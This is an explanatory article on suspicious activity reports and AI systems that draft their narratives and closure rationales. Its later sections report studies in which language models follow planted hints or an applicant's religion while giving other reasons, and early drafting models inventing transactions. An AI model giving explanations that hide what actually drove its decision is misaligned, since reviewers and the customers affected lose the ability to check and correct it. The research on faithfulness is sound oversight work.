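# AI-written justifications that few people read: suspicious activity reports and other compliance records

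## What a suspicious activity report is and who is meant to read it

A suspicious activity report (SAR) is a confidential report that a bank or other regulated firm files with the authorities when it suspects crime. Most countries require a similar report, sometimes called a suspicious transaction report or suspicious matter report. The reports go to a financial intelligence unit (FIU), a national body that analyses them and passes them to investigators. In the United States this is the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. The central part of a SAR is the narrative, a free-text section in which the firm explains who did what and why it looks suspicious. AI systems now draft many of these narratives.

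A SAR narrative is a written justification, which raises the question of what any written justification is worth if nobody has the capacity to check it. The financial-crime writer Kellerman notes in *FinCEN and the Data Dilemma* that FinCEN has about 300 staff and received 4.6 million SARs in 2023. But FinCEN is only one of the intended readers, and some of the others see the narrative before it leaves the bank.

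### From alert to filed report

The American duty to report suspicious activity comes from the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970. According to *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, a bank must file a report when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money comes from crime, that the customer is trying to evade the Act's reporting rules, or that the transaction has no lawful purpose the bank can find in the facts it has. The bank does not have to prove a crime. Bank examiners work from a manual by the FFIEC, the council in which US bank regulators agree on common standards, and the FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* leaves investigation to law enforcement.

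In an invented example, the owner of a furniture-repair shop told the bank on opening an account to expect about $6,000 in cash a month. Over three weeks, the owner makes eleven cash deposits at four branches, totaling $102,300. Each deposit is on a different day and is between $8,900 and $9,700. Most of the money leaves within days by wire to a trading company abroad.

None of these deposits triggers a currency transaction report (CTR), the form that US institutions must file when a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day. A CTR records names, addresses, identification numbers and amounts. It has no narrative, because nobody has to suspect anything. (Dutch firms file both kinds under one name, unusual transaction reports, and according to Kellerman the Dutch FIU treats those based on suspicion as leads and the automatic ones mostly as background.)

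Splitting up cash transactions to stay below the CTR threshold is called structuring, and it is illegal in its own right. FinCEN and the bank regulators clarified in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that a run of deposits near $10,000 does not by itself oblige a bank to file a SAR. The bank needs some reason to suspect that the customer *meant* to evade the CTR. No field in the transaction data records intent, so someone has to argue for it in the SAR's narrative.

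The reporting process usually starts with monitoring software. Some systems apply fixed rules, such as flagging repeated cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000, while others compare customers with their own history or with similar customers. An inheritance or the sale of a house can also trigger an alert, so an alert alone does not establish suspicion. For that reason, according to the FFIEC, the filing deadline of 30 days (60 if the bank cannot identify a suspect) runs only from the point when a review gives the bank grounds to call the activity suspicious.

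An analyst does that review. For the shop owner, the analyst pulls the account statements and what the bank learned about the business when it took on the customer, perhaps searches the news, and then writes a conclusion with a recommendation. The file goes to a final decision maker, who may be one manager or a committee.

If the bank decides not to report, it records its reasons for dismissing the alert in an internal note called a closure rationale. In this example, the note might say that the cash came from selling workshop machinery and that no further action is needed. There is some dispute about how much a bank has to write. The FFIEC manual tells banks to document the specific reason for filing or not filing. FinCEN answered in 2025 that banks are not required or expected to document a decision not to file, and that a short statement will usually do for those that choose to. The manual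 now carries a notice referring examiners to that answer. The consultancy Wipfli objects in *New SAR guidance* that regulators have repeatedly penalised institutions and then ordered them to improve these same records. A compliance officer who has been through one of those cases will probably keep documenting decisions not to file.

If the bank decides to report, it fills in an electronic form with boxes for the type of activity, fields for the people and accounts involved, and the narrative. The FFIEC wants the narrative to cover who, what, when, where, why and how, with individual dates and amounts where possible instead of one total. In the shop owner's case, the analyst describes the deposits, contrasts them with the expected $6,000 a month, and adds that the wires abroad have no evident connection with furniture repair.

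The bank may attach one spreadsheet of transactions to the SAR, no larger than a megabyte. It keeps the rest of its evidence on file for five years, and the authorities can request it without a subpoena. Unless they make that separate request, people reading the SAR see only the bank's account of that evidence.

The finished report goes into FinCEN's database. Authorised agencies can search the database through FinCEN's portal, and as of March 2023 nine federal agencies also had agreements to download the data into their own systems, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024).

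### Who reads which text

No single reader sees the whole trail. The table sets out the main ones.

| Reader | What they have in front of them | What they look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewing manager or committee | The analyst's findings and recommendation, and the draft narrative | Whether the facts support filing or closing |
| Internal audit | The bank's procedures and a selection of case files | Whether the compliance programme works as the bank says it does |
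| Bank examiners | A sample of alerts, closure rationales and filed SARs | Reasonable decisions, filing on time, accurate and complete narratives |
| FIU analysts | The database as a whole, and reports that stand out in it | Trends, patterns, cases to pass on |
| Police and federal investigators | Reports that match a name or account | New suspects, associates, accounts and assets |
| Prosecutors | Reports connected with a case | Grounds for obtaining evidence, such as bank records by subpoena |

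Management must notify the board of directors that the bank has filed SARs, but the FFIEC accepts a summary or a table of totals, so directors need not read the reports themselves.

Examiners and investigators need rather different things from the same report. Under the FFIEC examination manual, examiners follow an alert through the entire process, sample decisions both to file and not to file, and test whether filed narratives are accurate, thorough and clear about why the activity is suspicious. But the manual also treats suspicion as a subjective judgement. Examiners are told to concentrate on whether the bank has a sound process for deciding, and generally should not criticise its interpretation of the facts. This is sensible, since the bank knows more about the customer than an examiner does, but it means that examiners mostly check whether the bank has made an argument, and only to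 a limited extent whether the argument is right.

Investigators want leads they can follow up. GAO surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies and estimated that 72% of those who conducted investigations from 2015 through 2018 had used BSA reports to do so. They most often found the reports relevant for identifying new subjects or expanding an existing case. The figure covers CTRs as well as SARs, and it measures the share of people who used any report, not the share of reports that were used. An investigator can use a clumsy narrative if it contains an account number nobody knew about, but will get very little from a tidy one that satisfies the examiner by answering all six questions and only restates the spreadsheet.

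### Useful by law, and closed to the customer

In the U.S. Code's chapter *Monetary Transactions* (2020), Congress defined the reporting system's purpose as requiring reports that are "highly useful" in criminal, tax or regulatory investigations, or in intelligence work against terrorism. The matching Treasury rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *31 CFR 1010.301* (2010), is a single sentence in which the Secretary "hereby determines" that the required reports have a high degree of usefulness. This covers the reports as a class, so nobody has to determine that an individual report, such as the one on the furniture shop, is useful.

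Lawmakers later required the Attorney General to report every year on how often the reports lead to subpoenas and other legal process, how much time passes before anyone uses them, and how far they contributed to arrests and convictions (U.S. Code, notes to the same provision). GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) reviewed the first such effort and found that none of the agencies the Justice Department contacted had supplied those statistics, and most did not collect them. FinCEN could not give banks comprehensive feedback on whether their reports had helped anyone, so filers had little to learn from except examiners' comments.

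Under *31 U.S.C. § 5318*, a bank and its employees are not liable to any person for making a report or for failing to tell the customer about it. FFIEC notes that this safe harbor also covers voluntary reports below the dollar thresholds. The government can still penalise a bank for failing to report. Banks have much less to fear from a weak report than from a missing one, which is one reason they file so many.

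SARs are confidential. A bank may not tell anyone involved in a transaction that it has reported it, and must not reveal even that no SAR exists. If a private litigant subpoenas a SAR, the bank has to refuse and notify FinCEN. These rules exist because disclosure could alert suspects, discourage filing and endanger the people who file. FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), issued with the bank regulators in September, explains what banks may still say. Staff can ask about the source of funds, discuss the transactions and the bank's concerns about them, or tell a customer that the bank is closing the account over suspected fraud, even if a well-informed customer could deduce that a SAR exists.

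The shop owner may get a chance to explain the deposits if the bank asks, but will never see the narrative or be able to respond to it. If the sentence about the wires is wrong, one of the readers in the table has to correct it, even though the owner is best placed to notice the mistake.

### Retrieved, read, checked, acted on

Suppose the bank files its report on the shop owner. Four separate things can then happen to the report, and people often say it was "used" without distinguishing among them.

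When a federal agent investigating the foreign trading company searches for its name and the SAR appears among sixty results, the agent has *retrieved* the report. According to GAO, FinCEN's portal captures data on access, and agencies that hold their own copies must keep logs, but FinCEN does not track the use of those copies. Such records can show that someone accessed a report, but they are poor evidence that the person understood its argument.

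After reading the report's narrative, the agent believes that a furniture repairer has been sending large sums abroad for no evident reason, but that belief is only as reliable as the sentence the analyst wrote.

To *check* the report, the agent must compare it with other evidence. The agent asks the bank for its supporting documents and other records on the shop. The deposits are as described. But a loan file, which the analyst never opened, contains an import contract between the shop and the trading company, and the wires match the invoices. The report's sentence about the wires was false, and a reader could not have known that from the narrative alone.

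The report is *acted on* when it changes a decision. The agent might drop the laundering theory but keep the structuring question open, since structuring is illegal if its purpose is to evade the CTR, wherever the cash came from. Or the agent might remove the shop owner from the list of subjects. This also counts as acting on the report, since GAO asked in its survey about eliminating subjects as one of the uses of a report.

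The four do not always come in this order. An agent who goes straight from the narrative to a subpoena acts before checking the narrative, then checks it against the subpoenaed records. Software can also use a report that no person opens. Kellerman argues that FIUs are turning SARs from reports that somebody must review by hand into searchable data, in which case the volume of reports may matter less than it seems. But such a search may need only the names and account numbers.

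### When a document counts as ritual

*Ritual documentation* means documents whose production satisfies a requirement but whose content changes no decision by the writer or reader. Research on symbolic compliance offers fuller theories of why organisations produce these documents, but this working definition does not depend on the reason.

One way to test whether a narrative is ritual is to ask whether anyone, inside the bank or outside it, would have acted differently if it had given a different but equally well-formed reason for suspicion. If the agent needed only the match on the trading company's name, nobody would have, and the narrative was ritual even though the report as a whole was useful. An analyst can write a careful, honest narrative that is still ritual, so the label doesn't imply bad faith.

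An unopened report is weak evidence for the label, at least early on. A SAR from this March may match a search three years from now, so a fair test has to cover several years. Reuse inside the bank counts against the label. FFIEC expects banks to have criteria for escalating repeat SARs on the same account and for deciding whether to close it, and a manager who rereads last year's narrative before making that decision counts as a reader. The prospect of a reader can also matter, if an analyst who knows that an examiner may pull the file looks harder before deciding. Some criminals may avoid banks because banks report, but this deterrence doesn't count against the label, because it comes from the duty to file and would remain even if every narrative were interchangeable.

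The strongest evidence against the label may come before anyone files a report. An analyst who has to explain in writing why the wire transfers make no sense for a furniture shop may look for a reason they would, find the import contract in the loan file, and change the recommendation. The writing has then changed a decision without any outside reader, provided the analyst actually looked.

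## How AI systems write the narrative and the audit trail

Banks want help with SARs mainly because writing them is slow. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025), which describes a drafting system component by component, cites a FinCEN estimate that the last stages of preparing a SAR take 25 to 315 minutes.

Naik and colleagues first tried giving the case data to general-purpose language models, the kind behind chatbots, and asking for a narrative. They used models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are now several generations old. The models handled simple cases that fit a standard format. On cases with several suspects, overlapping crimes and long transaction histories, the drafts included made-up interactions and transactions, even when the instructions explicitly said to add nothing. Checking and correcting the drafts used up all the time the models had saved.

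### Inside Co-Investigator AI

Co-Investigator AI splits the job among about a dozen components. Most are "agents", programs that each handle one task and pass on the result. Suppose the alert on the furniture-repair shop entered this system.

The first component turns the raw data (transactions, account details, customer identifiers, risk signals) into structured summaries. A privacy filter then masks names and other sensitive details, because later steps send text to language models outside the company. The filter later restores the real details in the draft so that an investigator can read it.

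Next, the system estimates the type of crime. Scanning tools search the records and any free text for red flags and sort them into broad categories, such as unusual payment behaviour. Statistical models built from many decision trees combine these flags with the customer's history and links to other people. The models then rank possible crimes, such as elder exploitation, romance scams or money-mule schemes, and give each a confidence score.

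A planning agent uses that list to choose which of seven specialist agents to start. The specialists cover transaction fraud, payment volume and speed, country risk, the wording of messages, geographic anomalies, account health and payment disputes. For the shop owner, one might flag how quickly the money leaves the account and another might assess the country it goes to. A separate agent searches news reports and sanctions lists. Since the guess about the crime comes first, a wrong guess can also affect what the system looks for.

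The narrative agent writes a draft from all these findings, reasoning step by step and scoring its confidence in each part. It can draw on stored regulations, earlier narratives and earlier cases of the same type. The stored narratives keep the bank's reports consistent, though they probably also make new reports resemble old ones.

A validation agent then checks the draft's amounts, dates, places and identities against the original data, and the risks it describes against what the specialists found. It flags anything that is missing or doesn't match. A language model judges whether the text is coherent, and fixed rules test for required elements. A feedback agent reports any problems to the investigator.

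These checks should catch a wrong deposit total. They are much less likely to catch the false statement that the shop owner's wires had no evident connection with furniture repair. The validation agent tests the draft against the evidence the system collected, and that statement is consistent with the evidence unless some component has loaded the loan file that contains the import contract.

The investigator gets the draft in an editor, corrects and completes it, and the corrections feed into later drafts. Naik and colleagues say they avoided an "approve-and-go" design, although a busy investigator could still use the system that way.

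### What the evaluation measured

Before deployment, an automated test compares the system's drafts with narratives that investigators wrote. One part checks the dates, amounts and names in the introduction. Another scores the body on seven compliance dimensions, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to rate how similar the two texts are in meaning. This is a reasonable way to find missing facts, but it uses the investigators' narratives as the standard, so if they wrote those mainly to satisfy examiners, drafts that do the same will score high.

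For the main evaluation, six experienced investigators at a global fintech company rated drafts from 1 to 5. Completeness averaged 3.52 and time savings 3.06. Naik and colleagues divided these averages by five to get percentages, so 3.06 became 61%, and in their conclusion they present this as saving investigators around 61% of their time. The figure is an opinion score slightly above the middle of the scale, and the same conversion would give a draft with the lowest possible rating a time saving of 20%. The 100% for detecting location anomalies also means that the raters gave top marks, not that the system found every anomaly.

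The evaluation doesn't include the number of drafts the six people rated. None of the six was a bank examiner, FIU analyst or police investigator. The ratings are decent evidence that experienced staff found the drafts a usable starting point, but they don't measure whether the finished reports helped anyone outside the company.

### From a risk score to a sentence

Some alerts come from a statistical model whose only output is a number. An analyst can't give "the score was 0.94" as a reason for suspicion, so some banks add a second step that turns the score into prose.

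*Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a pipeline at OCBC, a bank in Singapore. The pipeline looks for money mules, people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. The model uses 280 features of each customer, such as account age and the ratio of money coming in to money going out. Each week it scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases, and analysts can investigate about 100 of them.

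The pipeline explains a score by computing *SHAP values*, which assign each feature a share of the difference between the customer's score and the average score. The method comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players according to what each one contributes.

Take an invented model with only two features and a risk score from 0 to 100:

| Features the model takes into account | Score |
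| --- | --- |
| None (the average customer) | 10 |
| Deposits just under $10,000 | 30 |
| Fast wires abroad | 20 |
| Both | 70 |

How much the deposits add depends on the order. If they come first, they raise the score from 10 to 30. If the wires come first, the deposits raise it from 20 to 70. The SHAP value is the average over all possible orders:

- deposits: ½ × [(30 − 10) + (70 − 20)] = 35
- wires: ½ × [(20 − 10) + (70 − 30)] = 25

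Together, the features' contributions account for the 60-point difference between this customer's score and the average. With 280 features, there are too many possible orders of adding them to go through one by one, but a faster algorithm, TreeSHAP, calculates the contributions exactly for models built from decision trees.

The 35 points show how far the deposits moved the model's score, but not whether the shop owner meant to evade a currency transaction report or had an innocent reason for the deposits. A person or an AI system still has to make that judgment.

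At OCBC, a language model writes an explanation of the risk score. It receives the score and the ten features with the largest SHAP values, positive or negative. Each feature comes with a plain description, the customer's figure, and the median and 90th percentile for comparison. The model's instructions are to identify red flags that explain the score, avoid jargon, cite only the supplied features and not speculate. For example, it turns a feature named `txn_credit_p7d_p180d_ratio_sum`, with a SHAP value of +0.34, into a sentence about a sudden rise in incoming money compared with the account's longer-term level. The output format has fields for red flags, reasons and supporting features, but no obvious place for any of the ten features that lowered the score.

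Zhang and colleagues tested three language models on 20 alerts, with evaluators who did not know which model had written each text. GPT-OSS-120B, the model the bank chose, scored 4.20 out of 5 for factual accuracy, 3.50 for matching the data to a recognised mule pattern, 3.35 for actionability and 2.90 for completeness. Across the three models, the most common errors were misreading the ratio of money in to money out and exaggerating SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten. The pipeline expresses SHAP values in log-odds, so a value of 0.34 multiplies the odds that the customer is a mule by about 1.4, while 3.4 would multiply them by about 30. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed mules, so the test couldn't show how convincing the prose would be about an innocent customer.

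One of the published sample texts states that "the entity" has been around for over 32 years and suggests that someone may be exploiting established accounts. The model's most influential feature is the number of days since the customer's birth, so the entity was quite possibly a 32-year-old person. If so, part of the written reason for the alert made no sense, although the analyst confirmed the case as a mule.

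The analysts liked the written explanations. An earlier version had shown them charts of SHAP values, which took a long time to interpret. They reported that the texts let them judge whether an alert was plausible before starting a full investigation, and "draw attention to specific non-financial red flags" that they might not usually monitor. They also saw a use for the texts with accounts that showed suspicious behaviour but had moved little money so far, which they could watch for a few weeks instead of dismissing. If analysts do this because of the texts, then the texts affect how alerts are handled and aren't just a formality.

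OCBC collected this feedback from its own team of three. It also reports that analysts confirmed 89% of the new system's alerts as mules, up from 61% under the old rules, while monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302. But the bank replaced the detection method and added the prose in the same pipeline, so these figures don't show how much each change contributed. The analysts who confirmed the alerts had also read the prose, which may have influenced their decisions.

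OCBC wrote these texts for sorting alerts, not for filing. But the evaluators judged how actionable a text was partly by whether an analyst could copy it into the alert write-up without rewording it, so some of the text will probably end up in the bank's records.

### A report that rested on no payments

*KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) reports a simpler way for generated prose to go wrong. KONTOGRAPH is an experimental system that monitors instant euro payments and drafts parts of SAR narratives. It explains an alert by working out what change would have prevented it. Sometimes the explanation is a set of payments, such as two transfers without which the score would have stayed below the threshold. In other cases it is an aggregate indicator, such as an unusual weekly total, and identifies no particular payment.

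The software put both kinds of answer into the same template. For the aggregate kind, this produced "The alert rests on 0 related payment(s)", followed by a colon and nothing else. The sentence implied that the alert rested on specific transactions when there were none to list. Abolfadl wrote separate wording for the aggregate kind, stating that the indicator does not by itself identify conduct to report.

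Abolfadl calls the fault characteristic of automated report writing because the text is fluent whether or not the system has evidence for it. One case from a single-author project with simulated payments can't show how common the fault is, and it came from a fill-in template, not a language model. The reasoning is still convincing, because a SAR narrative has to explain why the activity is suspicious, and software required to give an explanation will give one even when it lacks the evidence. The template at least printed a zero that a careful reader could notice. A language model would be more likely to write a natural sentence around the gap or fill it with invented details. In early tests for Co-Investigator AI, the models made up transactions.

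### Reasons for closing an alert

Most alerts never lead to a SAR, so banks could write far more text about closed alerts than about reported ones. They are not required to document these closures, but many may do so anyway once software can write a page of reasons in seconds.

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) presents a system that recommends dismissing an alert, monitoring the customer or escalating the case, and writes a rationale for its choice. The language model receives evidence from bank policy, the customer's file, the transactions and similar past cases. Each item of evidence has an identifier, and every paragraph of the rationale must cite at least one. The model must also list contradicting or missing evidence separately, which OCBC's format does not require. If the rationale cites an item that doesn't exist or gets an amount wrong, a checking program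 sends it back for correction.

A model can cite real evidence that played no part in its decision. To test for this, Torres and colleagues remove an important piece of cited evidence and run the model again. If the evidence mattered, the reasoning or the recommendation should change in the expected direction. This tests *faithfulness*, the degree to which a stated reason is the one that produced the decision.

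| Measure | Language model alone | With evidence bundle | With evidence bundle and removal-type checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citations that point to a real item | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences whose cited evidence contains the names and figures mentioned | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Faithfulness when evidence is missing | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

These improvements are large, but they were measured on synthetic alerts. The full system still escalated only 75% of the alerts it should have. It recommended dismissing or monitoring the remaining quarter, and wrote a rationale for each. Torres and colleagues do not score those rationales separately. If the citations in them were about as good as those in the system's other rationales, an examiner who pulled one of these files would find a wrong decision with a well-cited rationale.

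### The audit trail

Some systems also record how they reached their conclusions. At OnePay, an American fintech company, an alert starts an AI agent that gathers the customer's records, checks them against company policy, searches the web and writes a full investigation report. The report recommends whether to escalate or close the case, and a human analyst decides. The agent also produces a log of the data it retrieved, the analysis it ran and the reasoning behind its conclusion.

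Early versions of the agent, given loose instructions, skipped data sources and reached conclusions too early, so OnePay imposed a fixed order of steps. The company also found that when the agent misapplied a policy, the policy was almost always ambiguous. Staff rewrote the ambiguous passages, which also helped the human analysts. OnePay gives no performance figures for the agent, but this is a plausible example of written reasons leading a company to clarify its policies before any outsider reads those reasons.

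A log like this could show whether the writer of a narrative looked at the relevant records. In the shop owner's case, a list of retrieved files would show that the agent never opened the loan file, a fact the narrative alone would not reveal. The logged reasoning is weaker evidence than the list of files, because a language model wrote it and the stated reasons may not be the real ones.

KONTOGRAPH's log instead protects against a bank improving its reasons after the fact. It stores the model version, the code version and the explanation shown at the time of the decision. Each entry also carries a digital fingerprint of the one before, so later tampering can be detected. The log doesn't correct reasons that were bad from the start, so it would have kept the sentence about zero payments unchanged.

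### How many banks use these systems

Surveys show wide use of AI in compliance, but their categories are too broad to show how many firms use it to draft narratives. In *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 24% of financial firms had fully deployed AI for anti-money-laundering work and customer checks, and another 28% were piloting or developing it. More than half of the firms surveyed were fintech companies, which adopt AI faster than traditional banks.

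Chartis Research's *AI in Financial Crime and Compliance* (2025) surveyed 125 banks and credit unions. It carries the branding of Hawk, which sells this kind of software. The survey found that 38% used generative AI in regulatory reporting, which includes much more than SARs, and 35% used it in case management and investigations. But 48% either used no AI in regulatory reporting or left its use to individual employees, so some of the 38% may be institutions where staff paste text into a chatbot.

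FNBO, a bank in Omaha, reports that AI agents halve the time its staff need to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). The chief executive of Pinnacle Financial Partners says the company already uses AI for anti-money-laundering and Bank Secrecy Act compliance (S&P Global, 2026). BMO and Amalgamated Bank were among the first to work with an investigation agent from the banking-software company FIS and the AI developer Anthropic (A-Team Insight, *FIS and Anthropic Target AML Investigations with Agentic AI*).

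These banks seem to be ahead of most of the industry. In the survey by Chartis Research, only 12% of respondents had AI operational or in use at scale for case management and investigations, and more than half were still exploring or piloting it. The share of filed narratives drafted by software is unknown.

### What counts as a good narrative

The evaluations differ a great deal in quality, but they have similar ideas about who the reader is.

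| System | What the evaluation scores | Who or what does the scoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Co-Investigator AI (Naik and colleagues) | Similarity to past narratives, completeness, perceived time savings | A language model and six company investigators |
| OCBC's pipeline (Zhang and colleagues) | Accuracy, match with known mule patterns, completeness, actionability | Blinded evaluators, plus feedback from the bank's analysts |
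| Alert triage (Torres and colleagues) | Correct escalation, valid citations, support from evidence, faithfulness | Automatic measures |

*AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2025) reviews the wider field and describes similar benefits of automated SAR drafting: less work for investigators, faster filing, and closer alignment with regulators' expectations. The paper's own system, which answers questions for customer checks, is scored on faithfulness and answer relevance.

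These measures include usefulness, but only to the bank's own staff. None of the three evaluations in the table included feedback from FIU analysts or police investigators on whether a narrative gave them a lead, saved them a search or sent them after the wrong person.

Measuring how useful a text is to its reader isn't especially hard. In *Reasoning Externalization for Faithful Large Language Model Narratives of Stock Return Predictions* (2026), ten people interested in investing compared two versions of AI-written texts about stocks without knowing which version was which. They rated how useful each text was for making a decision and whether it helped them judge how far to rely on it. Automatic tests measured faithfulness separately. The study was very small, with ten amateurs judging two cases each. The same design would also work for SARs, but the readers would need permission to see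 confidential reports.

The claims about outside readers are so far second-hand. In *Regulators say SARs reports written with LLMs are ‘more accurate’*, O'Donoghue reports that regulators have praised the quality of AI-assisted SARs. The source is a payments executive at SWIFT, the interbank messaging network, who was speaking at a webinar co-hosted by a compliance-software vendor. The article quotes no regulator. Even if the executive is right, a regulator's praise is weak evidence that investigators find the reports useful.

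## What a reviewer can and cannot catch before filing

The analyst who approves an AI-drafted narrative may be the only person who reads it closely. A manager might look only at the recommendation, and an investigator may never open the report, so anything the analyst misses will probably stay in the record.

Some errors are factual. A draft might report twelve deposits at the furniture-repair shop when there were eleven, and an analyst can catch that by counting them in the account statements. The false statement about the wires is harder to catch, but an analyst who opens the loan file will see the import contract.

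A draft can also give an unfaithful reason, one that didn't produce the alert or the recommendation. Suppose a system recommends escalating a case because the owner's name resembles names in earlier cases, but its draft cites deposits just under $10,000. The deposits are real and a sensible ground for suspicion, so the analyst could check every sentence against the file and find nothing wrong.

An investigator may not mind an unfaithful explanation, since the deposits are worth following up whatever caused the software to flag them. Faithfulness matters more in a closure rationale, which an examiner reads as evidence of how the bank decides. It also matters to customers if a bank unknowingly treats people differently because of their names.

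### Testing whether a stated reason is the real one

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of ways to grade medical AI, points out that a model's answer can be complete and correct even though the stated reasoning did not cause it. No checklist applied to the text will detect this. Researchers have to change something the model receives and see what happens. A common method is to plant a hint:

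1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to C, since the hint very probably caused the switch.
4. Look for the professor in the model's explanation.

If the explanation contains only subject-matter arguments for C, it has left out what changed the answer.

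Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models followed planted cues, such as an expert's supposed opinion or a pattern in the position of the right answers, without mentioning them. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) tested six kinds of hint on models that write out their reasoning at length before answering. When the models followed a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

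*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes both studies and extends the test to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The hints changed a model's answer 10,276 times, and the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. Individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% this time, which Young attributes to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A different method of classifying the same texts raised the overall rate to 82.6%. These percentages depend so much on the set-up that they are rough guides at best.

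Some differences between hints are large enough to take seriously. Models acknowledged a supposedly stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, but a claim about their own earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. This is a problem for banks because some drafting systems receive earlier narratives and decisions as background, and a past conclusion could influence a new one without being listed among the reasons.

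Young also compared the models' reasoning before they answered with the final answers shown to users. A keyword search, cruder than the main test, found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts and 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. OCBC chose the same model to write its alert explanations, but there it explains another model's score, and a reviewer can compare the prose with the SHAP values. A bank that let such a model decide on alerts itself and kept only the final text would discard the reasoning, which is more informative.

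In a test closer to banking, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, made small changes to loan, job and university applications and checked whether the decisions changed. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 received two versions of a loan application that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one and gave the debt-to-income ratio as the reason. It approved the other on the ground that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither explanation mentioned religion.

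Across 2,500 synthetic loan applications, the model approved the minority-religion version 3.7 percentage points more often. Where the decision flipped, its explanations cited religion only 12.4% of the time. Another model, Gemma 3 27B, approved 4.8 points more applications when the text suggested good English, and 4.4 points more when the tone was formal. These are small average effects in models that are a few generations old. But a loan officer who read any one of the flipped files would see an ordinary argument about debt and income, and couldn't detect the problem without the other version, which a reviewer doesn't have.

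Researchers can test a particular explanation in the same way. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of code that returns a random number. Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the number's range in 26 of 30 attempts, and the proposed explanation was that the parameter names `max` and `min` had misled the model. If so, renaming them should help. With the names `a` and `b`, the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

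A full investigation with 5 to 15 such experiments costs about $1 to $2. A bank could likewise replace the shop owner's name, run the alert thirty times and see whether the recommendation changes. That costs little compared with an analyst's time, but someone first has to suspect that the name matters, and an analyst reading a finished draft has no particular reason to. There is also no good shortcut yet. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that read a model's internal activity, and none helped an AI investigator predict which changes would alter the model's behaviour.

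These tests also have limits. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) notes that there is no gold-standard measure of faithfulness, because nobody has an independent record of the model's actual reasoning to compare with. Removing evidence, as Torres and colleagues did for alert triage, can also mislead. If the system still recommends escalation after the deposits are removed from the file, the deposits may never have mattered, or the wires may have been enough without them.

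A good hit rate also doesn't show that the written reasons are the real ones. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent association between unfaithfulness and whether the answer was right, but unfaithfulness in the final answer rose with the model's uncertainty, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. If alerts follow the same pattern, the written reasons are least trustworthy in the borderline cases where a reader most needs them.

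### What the analyst's approval means

Lawyers at Jenner & Block say in Law360's *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings* (2024) that regulators expect compliance staff and management to make the decision to file. A bank also can't shift its liability to the company that sells it the AI tool. This establishes who is responsible for the report, but not what the analyst did before approving it. The approval click looks the same whether the analyst spent forty minutes with the case file or forty seconds with the draft.

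An analyst's approval can turn an unfaithful reason into the bank's actual reason for filing. This happens if the analyst studies the deposits, independently concludes that they look like structuring, and is prepared to close the case if the reasons do not hold up. If the analyst signs only because the text is convincing, nobody has made the judgement that the narrative describes. The value of approval therefore depends heavily on how independently people judge a fluent draft.

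### How well people catch errors in drafts

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort.

In the experiment most like SAR review, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary-care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to the summary in PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Only one of the 20 dealt with all four, yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

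epocrates, a reference service for doctors, adds that 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts went out with no edits at all, while 13 to 15 physicians failed to fix the errors. If those ranges apply to each draft, seven to nine people sent it untouched, and at least four changed something but left the error in. A log showing that an analyst edited a narrative is therefore weak evidence that the analyst checked it. The study had no group of physicians who wrote replies from scratch, and they would have made mistakes too, so it doesn't show that the drafts made the replies worse.

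Experience helps reviewers catch AI errors, but less than a bank might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The test was harsh because the suggestions started out perfect and then had a 30% error rate. The suggestions were also just categories, without explanations, so persuasive prose did not cause the drop.

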